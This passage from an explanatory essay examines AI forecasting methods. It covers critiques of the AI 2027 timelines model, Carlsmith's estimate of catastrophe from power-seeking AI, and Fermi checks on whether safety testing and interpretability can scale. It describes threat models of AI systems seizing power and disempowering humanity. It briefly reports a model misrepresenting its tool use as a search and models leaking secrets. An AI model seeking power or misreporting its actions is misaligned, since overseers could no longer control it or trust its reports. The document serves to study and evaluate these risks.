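titotal ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. With the research speed-up included, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier data badly, and the "exponential" one fitted loosely. The backward run also implied that AI assistance had multiplied the speed of AI research by about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

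He also showed that the data were consistent with very different forecasts. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell the fits apart. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason to give some of the data more weight. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

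Two important inputs had no error bars. Every simulation started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published a range, and every superexponential run used 10%. titotal could find no explanation for the 10%, which he considered one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Some of titotal's sharpest criticisms were about differences between the code and the write-up. The write-up presented a forecast from an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates, chosen by judgement. The fit depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. The write-up reported that changing this ceiling made little difference, but the only values tested were above 1.5, the score being predicted. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. titotal had also accused the AI 2027 team of leaving the forecasters' ranges out of the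 write-up, and apologised when he found them in a table.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website had similar problems. It showed past AI models on a rising curve, with a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier. The forecasting model used 10% and did not generate the curve. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had both shared versions of the graph and cited new AI models that landed on the curve as support for the forecast.

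### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty within days and answered at length six months later. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) blamed the model's poor fit to the past largely on a bug in the research speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 (1 plus 0.87, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5).

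Correcting this on the 10% curve changes the 21 months to about 27, and the correction moved the full simulation's median by nine months. The corrected superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better, while the exponential one fits the earliest points worse. The authors say the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it, which would have revealed the bug.

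Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted larger changes. The most important was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. Together with the bug fix and some smaller changes, this moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. His model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Lifland also gave the 10% a range, which moved the median by only a month. That is weak evidence that the percentage matters little, because varying it in both directions mainly spreads the dates out and need not move the median. He expected uncertainty about the starting horizon to matter little, and the arithmetic supports this. Starting at 30 minutes instead of 15 saves less than a month on the 10% curve and 4.5 months with steady doubling, before any research speed-up.

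The authors apologised for the graph, in which they had since found a bug themselves. They added that its curve predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so comparing new AI systems with the model's actual forecast would have made the evidence for short timelines look stronger. However, the curve didn't come from the model, so comparing AI systems with it couldn't test the model.

They kept the superexponential curve but dropped one argument for it, about shrinking delays before companies release their models, after titotal showed that the argument counted against the curve if it was valid at all. They now rely mainly on METR's definition of a horizon, under which an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which exponential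 growth never does. Because of this argument, they now give superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%.

Even if the argument is right about where the curve ends, it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. The authors accept that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superhuman. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the formula is too aggressive at shorter horizons. But all of METR's data in 2025 came from those shorter horizons.

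They also answered the nanosecond test. They argued that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling, which would delay everything after it. This fixes the problem with the starting point, but the required horizon still barely affects the forecast. Raising it from ten years to ten million years adds only seven months on the 10% curve. Readers who accept that horizons will soon be infinite should accept this too, but others have good reason to doubt the curve.

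### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's conclusion was about more than the bugs. He had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objected to people treating this one as rigorous research and making life decisions because of it, which he said he had seen happen.

Lifland replies with the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores advanced AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming it is far off, while someone who avoids every costly commitment is assuming it could be close. He thinks combining a model with intuition is better than intuition alone.

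Michelle Ma makes a similar case in *The practical value of flawed models*, written days after the critique. She does praise the critique's technical work, and had turned off the superexponential curve herself when she tried the code. titotal recommended plans that hold up however AI turns out, but Ma doubts that good ones exist in AI policy. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first, so even rough evidence about dates is useful. She also thinks that far more people react too little to AI than too much.

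titotal had partly anticipated this in the critique. He declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought precise yearly predictions would only make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when events turned out stranger than expected. One of his readers added that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake America's. Lifland agrees that people should prefer robust plans, but points out that it is hard to tell which plans are robust without a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. titotal gave no such probabilities, which makes his advice difficult for the prospective law student to use.

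The exchange is good evidence for publishing models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get such careful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then listen. If Lifland had published only a date, nobody could have found the interpolation bug. But anyone who adopted the model's median in April 2025 would have had to push it back by 27 months before the end of the year, almost entirely because of repairs to the model rather than news about AI. Lifland himself did not rely on the model that heavily. His overall median when it was published was 2030, because he expected the factors it left out to cause more delay than acceleration.

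### The replacement model and the evidence since

On 31 December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts both timelines and takeoff. In this model, the time horizon grows with effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in chips or research also slows the horizon's growth. The model explicitly includes diminishing returns to research and no longer uses RE-Bench. Its new target, an "automated coder", is somewhat less demanding than a superhuman coder. Readers can change the model's inputs in a web app.

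The new model keeps the superexponential curve, and its central estimate is that each doubling of task length takes 8% less growth in effective compute than the last. When Vasco Grilo, commenting on titotal's critique, set that reduction to zero, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042. The new model fixes many of the old one's faults, but its date still depends heavily on a number that its authors chose mostly by intuition.

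It's too early to say whether the original forecast was right. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, five months from now. The authors have since added a note to the website saying 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland largely agreed with the host that the story aimed to get the broad course of AI development right, while many of its specific events were individually unlikely. He left open whether its dates represented a median or a most likely case. A superhuman coder in 2029 would therefore be later than in the story but well within the authors' published ranges.

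The doubling time can be checked sooner. In their December reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that GPT-5 had reached an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. This implied a doubling time of about seven months measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four from the publication of their model. In January 2026, titotal commented that METR's plain exponential, unlike the superexponential prediction, had held up for nearly a year.

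Later that month, METR published figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* that suggest a faster pace than its old trend of doubling every seven months. They put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, compared with 1.3 under the old trend. In March, METR issued a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. If the full 20% came off Opus 4.5 alone, there would still be about 2.1 doublings. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, close to the 4.5 months in the original model.

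The assumed pace looks right so far, but this doesn't confirm the curve that brought the date forward. Before any research speed-up, nine months of steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 2.0 doublings and the 10% curve gives 2.1, a difference too small for any measurement of AI systems to detect.

The two curves separate clearly only at longer horizons, which METR can no longer measure well. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about three hours, which the two curves reach only two months apart. Lifland expects the bend to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but the longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours. To test his guess directly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a month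 or more, and would have to pay people to complete them.

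## Multiplying probabilities into an estimate of catastrophic risk

A common way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to list the steps that would lead to it, give each one a probability, and multiply. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems outside human control cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

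### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would help those plans. He worries that because power helps with almost any objective, an APS system with a flawed objective would have a reason to take power from people and stop them from taking it back.

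| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
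| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. Even if the first two premises were certain, the product would be only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the later ones.

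Small changes to the inputs compound when multiplied. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a final estimate of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Nobody has evidence good enough to show that a premise deserves 40% rather than 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Ten points also matter more for the less likely premises. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

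### When the product is valid

The multiplication is exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and if the steps cover every route to the outcome. When they don't cover every route, the estimator has to add the rest:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe, although a premise fails)

For example, somebody might build and release APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound. The extra percentage point or two he adds implies a 1% to 2% chance of this kind of catastrophe in worlds where at least one premise is false.

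People often get the conditional probabilities wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example is the election analyst Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *The multiple stage fallacy*, the same reasoning gave Trump a 25% chance once he had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets by then gave him 74%.

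A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose Trump is equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage 90% of the time, or a weak one, who passes each stage 10% of the time. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so if he keeps passing, his chance rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third, and about 90% at each later one. His chance of passing all six is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27%, which is 17 times the 1.6% you get by multiplying six 50% chances.

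Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. This can make almost any event look unlikely, even one that has already happened. The person typically doesn't raise the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier stages having succeeded, and leaves out routes that skip a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the article, concedes that giving Trump a low probability at the start of the race may have been reasonable. The more likely error was to think that, after passing four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

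### Soares's review of Carlsmith

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so the estimate for any argument with n steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

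Carlsmith had named this bias himself and added an appendix with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%. That is little reassurance, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions. Soares gave his own figures for the same three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
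| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

The two arguments have the same number of steps, so their length can't explain why the products differ by a factor of 17. Measured as ratios, more than half of the gap comes from the last premise. Soares expected AI systems to pass quickly from being fairly harmless to being able to kill everyone, with little time in between for a trillion-dollar accident that might serve as a warning. He also expected the world to waste any such warning, as he thought it had wasted the one from covid. Carlsmith found the covid comparison fairly compelling, but thought that an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. Probability theory can't settle which of them was right, but breaking the argument into premises showed them what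 they disagreed about.

Soares also found some of the bias in his own numbers. When he quickly filled in probabilities for all six premises, he got 69% instead of 77%.

He also objected to giving catastrophe, rather than survival, the long list of requirements. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. The figures were illustrative, but they show that an equally modest-looking calculation can make catastrophe the likely result. Carlsmith replied that the three conditions aren't all strictly necessary. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%. The survival argument therefore has the same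 weakness as Carlsmith's, because it leaves out other routes to the outcome.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the related objection that Carlsmith's premises treat the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it might be more natural to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thought this framing could bias readers towards low estimates of the risk.

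### The opposite error

A short argument can leave unstated steps that should lower its probability. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 35% chance, even though every part sounds likely. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) connects Yudkowsky's criticism with the claim that people often fail to multiply the probabilities in such chains at all. Vivid detail makes this worse because it adds requirements while making the story easier to imagine.

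Carlsmith argued to Soares that people should judge some predictions by breaking them into parts and multiplying the probabilities. His example was a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks each argument has a true number of separate requirements, and that the skill is to find them without inventing more. For AI risk, three seemed to him close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He thought reasonable people could have largely separate doubts about each.

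Carlsmith advises making any factor that affects several steps a premise. In the election model, the forecaster would first ask whether Trump is a strong candidate, then estimate his chances separately for each answer. For AI risk, Carlsmith suggested a fast takeoff or general incompetence as possible common causes. He also considered raising his fifth probability, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may already be one in which people can't control it. But he saw little connection between how hard the technical problem is and when advanced AI arrives, and the criticism is weaker where steps are independent.

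*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how small overestimates accumulate when an estimator adds together many alternative routes to an outcome. If ten separate routes to a catastrophe each have a true probability of 1%, and somebody guesses 5% for each, the sum is 50% instead of 10%. According to the post, people seldom do this sum explicitly. They tend to say that there are many ways for something to happen, which leaves the exaggeration implicit.

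Another proposal is to use a range for each premise's probability, as Sandberg and colleagues did for the terms of the Drake equation. Bates used this approach in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. He got a best estimate of 1.6% and argued that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The overall probability of catastrophe can still be higher than 3%. For example, if there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the overall probability is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%. For a single yes-or-no event, this mean is the right number to act on. As with the Drake equation, using ranges doesn't change the mean if the uncertainties are independent, but it raises the mean if the premises' probabilities tend to be high or low together.

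### Does multiplying improve forecasts?

The decomposition experiments described earlier tested estimates of quantities, such as the world wheat harvest, so they provide little evidence on whether decomposition helps people estimate the probability of an event that will happen once or not at all. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, looked for evidence on that question and found very little. According to a 2006 review of forecasting research, few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The positive results it listed mostly came from splitting sales figures and other time series into parts such as trend and seasonal variation, which is quite unlike multiplying conditional probabilities.

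niplav first published this as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, and one reader answered that sports forecasters do it successfully. To estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup, they multiply its chances in each match. However, they have thousands of past matches to learn from, and Carlsmith had no past cases for most of his premises. Another reader observed that the evidence against decomposition was equally weak, and niplav changed the title to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*.

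niplav then ran a test on GPT-4, with 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been settled after the model's training. For each question, the model gave either a direct probability or a list of necessary factors with conditional probabilities to multiply. niplav put 75% on the direct forecasts doing better, but the decomposed ones won, with an average log score of −0.206 against −0.439. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so closer to zero is better. If these are natural logarithms, the scores correspond to putting 81% and 64% on the right answer.

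The result is interesting but inconclusive. The prompt for direct forecasts limited GPT-4 to giving a number, while the decomposition prompt required it to write out its reasoning, so the gain may have come from thinking longer. niplav put a 55% probability on a plain instruction to think step by step beating decomposition. A method that pushes probabilities towards zero will also score well if most of the answers are no. Many Metaculus questions also concern events within months, for which forecasters have some relevant history.

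For a test on people, niplav calculated that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours if they spent 20 minutes on each question and used one of the two methods, chosen at random. A training course could run this test with its own participants, though it should also give the control group a task that takes as much thought.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. If X is the catastrophe, then

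P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is not) × P(not sound)

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

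An error rate of one in a thousand is a generous assumption for academic work. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

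A safety argument for a particle accelerator in New York State put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is far larger than the risk it estimated. Two researchers found a real flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Correcting this gave an even lower estimate of the risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

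The same calculation applies when an AI company argues that its system is safe. If the company puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. Adding decimal places to the company's figure would be useless, but a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would help, because both would have to fail for the higher risk to apply.

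For moderate probabilities, the correction usually matters much less, and Ord and colleagues give an example in which it moves 10% only to 10.001%. But arguments about future AI are far less reliable than that example assumes. Carlsmith told Soares he had some doubt about the whole picture of AI systems as rational agents pursuing goals. If there is a 30% chance that this picture is wrong, Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate would fall to 3.9% if the risk in that case is 1%, or rise to 9.6% if it is 20%. Carlsmith had already tried to reflect some general doubts in the premises, so applying the full correction on top would partly count them twice.

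### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think forecasts of AI catastrophe should guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on, but point out that governments still have to prioritize some risks over others, and that they don't worry much about alien invasions. They call the forecasts "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look like measurement. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits and the laws of motion, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable theory nor a set of similar past events.

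The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares is good evidence for this view. Both had studied the question for years and agreed on much of the argument, but Carlsmith estimated the risk at 5% and Soares at 77%.

One answer is that governments routinely have nothing better than such estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which predates the essay, compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to rely on rough, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

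A Metaculus employee replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that explicit probabilities let people see who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Checking forecasters' accuracy works better for questions that will be settled soon than for the catastrophe itself, because nobody can build up a record of forecasting human extinction, and skill at predicting next year's AI systems may not carry over. Carlsmith's premises partly address this problem, since people will be able to see whether developers build APS systems and whether those systems do a trillion dollars of damage, though the second observation might come too late to be useful.

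How much precision a government needs depends on the policy. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and its drawbacks are as bad as adding 0.1 percentage points to that risk. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%, so Carlsmith and Soares could both support it without agreeing on a number. If the drawbacks were ten times as bad, the risk would have to be above 10%. Carlsmith would then have had to oppose the rule in April 2021 and support it in May 2022, and a legislator would have good reason to want better evidence than either of his estimates.

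## Checking whether a research agenda can work at the scale required

Asking whether a particular research agenda could succeed helps a researcher choose what to work on more than estimating the overall risk from AI, which gives little guidance. Many methods work in a small demonstration but would have to work on something thousands or billions of times larger before they reduced any risk. A Fermi estimate can show how big that difference in scale is.

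To check an agenda, a researcher names the quantity that success requires, such as a number of tests or an amount of compute. The researcher estimates how much is needed and how much is available, and states the gap in orders of magnitude. The researcher then looks for an assumption that would close the gap and tests it before doing anything else, because the agenda fails if the assumption is false.

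New researchers seem to need practice at this. MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors, reported that its summer 2023 participants were much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how the research would reduce risk. The deciding quantity can be something other than a size, such as the human overseer's error rate in the off-switch game.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

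Suppose the agenda is to show that a model is safe by testing its behaviour. If a serious failure occurs once in a million requests, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent test prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

If a model fails on one prompt in a million, testing 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million prompts. In general, finding a failure that occurs with probability p takes about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of success. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the same confidence level.

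*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million behaviour may still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets a million requests a day and fails once in a million, or once a day on average. This average is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one failure a day, which is only 63% because some days have several failures and others have none. A footnote in the paper puts that probability at about 1.

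Suppose success means no more than one catastrophic failure a year in a model that answers a billion requests a day, or about 3.7 × 10^11 a year. Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is low enough would take about 10^12 prompts without a failure, which is three years of the model's traffic. A large test might use a million prompts, which is a million times too few.

OpenAI has published one of the largest tests of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5.

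The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the true figure was 35.2. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But developers most need to predict large changes, and the method beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

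OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That rate is about six orders of magnitude higher than the one our hypothetical agenda needs. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. Running the same evaluations a thousand times as often might not have found them.

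### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The gap would be smaller if researchers could predict rare failures from near misses. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it handles safely in one test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance for each test prompt and looked at how the highest chance among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases.

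They found that if the riskiest prompt's chance of causing a failure is written as 10^−k, k often shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table gives a hypothetical example in which k shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 and then to 2.7.

| Number of prompts | Riskiest prompt's chance of causing a failure | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
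| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but the trend predicts that prompts from a million users would include one that routinely fails.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and a bias towards overestimating is safer than the reverse.

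In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state two assumptions behind these forecasts. The trend must continue in a straight line (on a suitable scale) far beyond the test data, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million defeats the model's safeguards, a test set of a million probably contains none of them, while ten billion real prompts contain about a hundred. The forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts and is too low.

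Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000 was too low by a factor of about 60. A forecast can therefore fail badly even when it extrapolates less than tenfold.

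They suggest fine-tuning models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic prompts. Such training can also make a model more predictable by making it less safe. When they removed a safeguard from the training, the forecasts improved, but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

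Angell and colleagues measure each prompt's risk by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000. Testing each prompt only once misses many failures this rare. One model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

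These methods would leave the hypothetical agenda about two orders of magnitude short, even if we could simply add their gains. More efficient sampling saves about one order of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three. Finding failures that occur at a rate of one in a million looks feasible, but ruling out a yearly catastrophe by testing alone does not.

The first assumption to test is that evaluation prompts represent what users will send. There is already reason to doubt this. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of rare failures vary substantially with the set of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic. A company that did so could use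 the first day's traffic to forecast the worst failure of the next month, then compare the forecast with what happened.

### Interpretability: was size the real obstacle?

Researchers could rely less on counting failures if they could look inside a model and recognise dangerous concepts. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept that people can understand.

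Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion active features, roughly 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

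The compute required is a bigger problem. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and represents each token with 10,000 numbers at each layer. A dictionary needs 10,000 parameters to detect each feature and another 10,000 to write it back. A dictionary of a billion features would therefore have 2 × 10^13 parameters, 200 times as many as the model. Training this dictionary for just one layer, on 1% of the model's training text, would take about twice as much compute as training the model. Anthropic likewise expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than the original training, and said the field needed far more efficient methods.

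This check suggests that the agenda needs cheaper dictionaries. The agenda also assumes that the features are useful for safety work, which researchers can test without a complete dictionary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported one such test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built from dictionary features did worse than a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. The gap was larger on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

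*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 data sets and similarly found no consistent advantage for dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) had already described a more basic fault. A feature that seems to represent words starting with a certain letter can fail to activate on some of those words because more specific features activate instead. Changing the size of the dictionary did not solve this.

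The evidence suggests that size was not the main obstacle, at least for detecting concepts that researchers can already name. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that dictionaries remain useful for finding such unknown concepts. Anthropic also used related tools to trace some of a model's reasoning, and reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. A researcher who wants to detect unknown dangers still has to account for the compute needed to capture rare features. For known dangers, a small experiment would have been a better first step than a larger dictionary.

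### Formal guarantees and the size of the world model

Some researchers want proofs instead of tests or features. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the actions satisfy the specification, or at least that the chance of violating it is below some limit. In principle, this would avoid the problem of rare failures, because a proof covers cases that nobody has tested.

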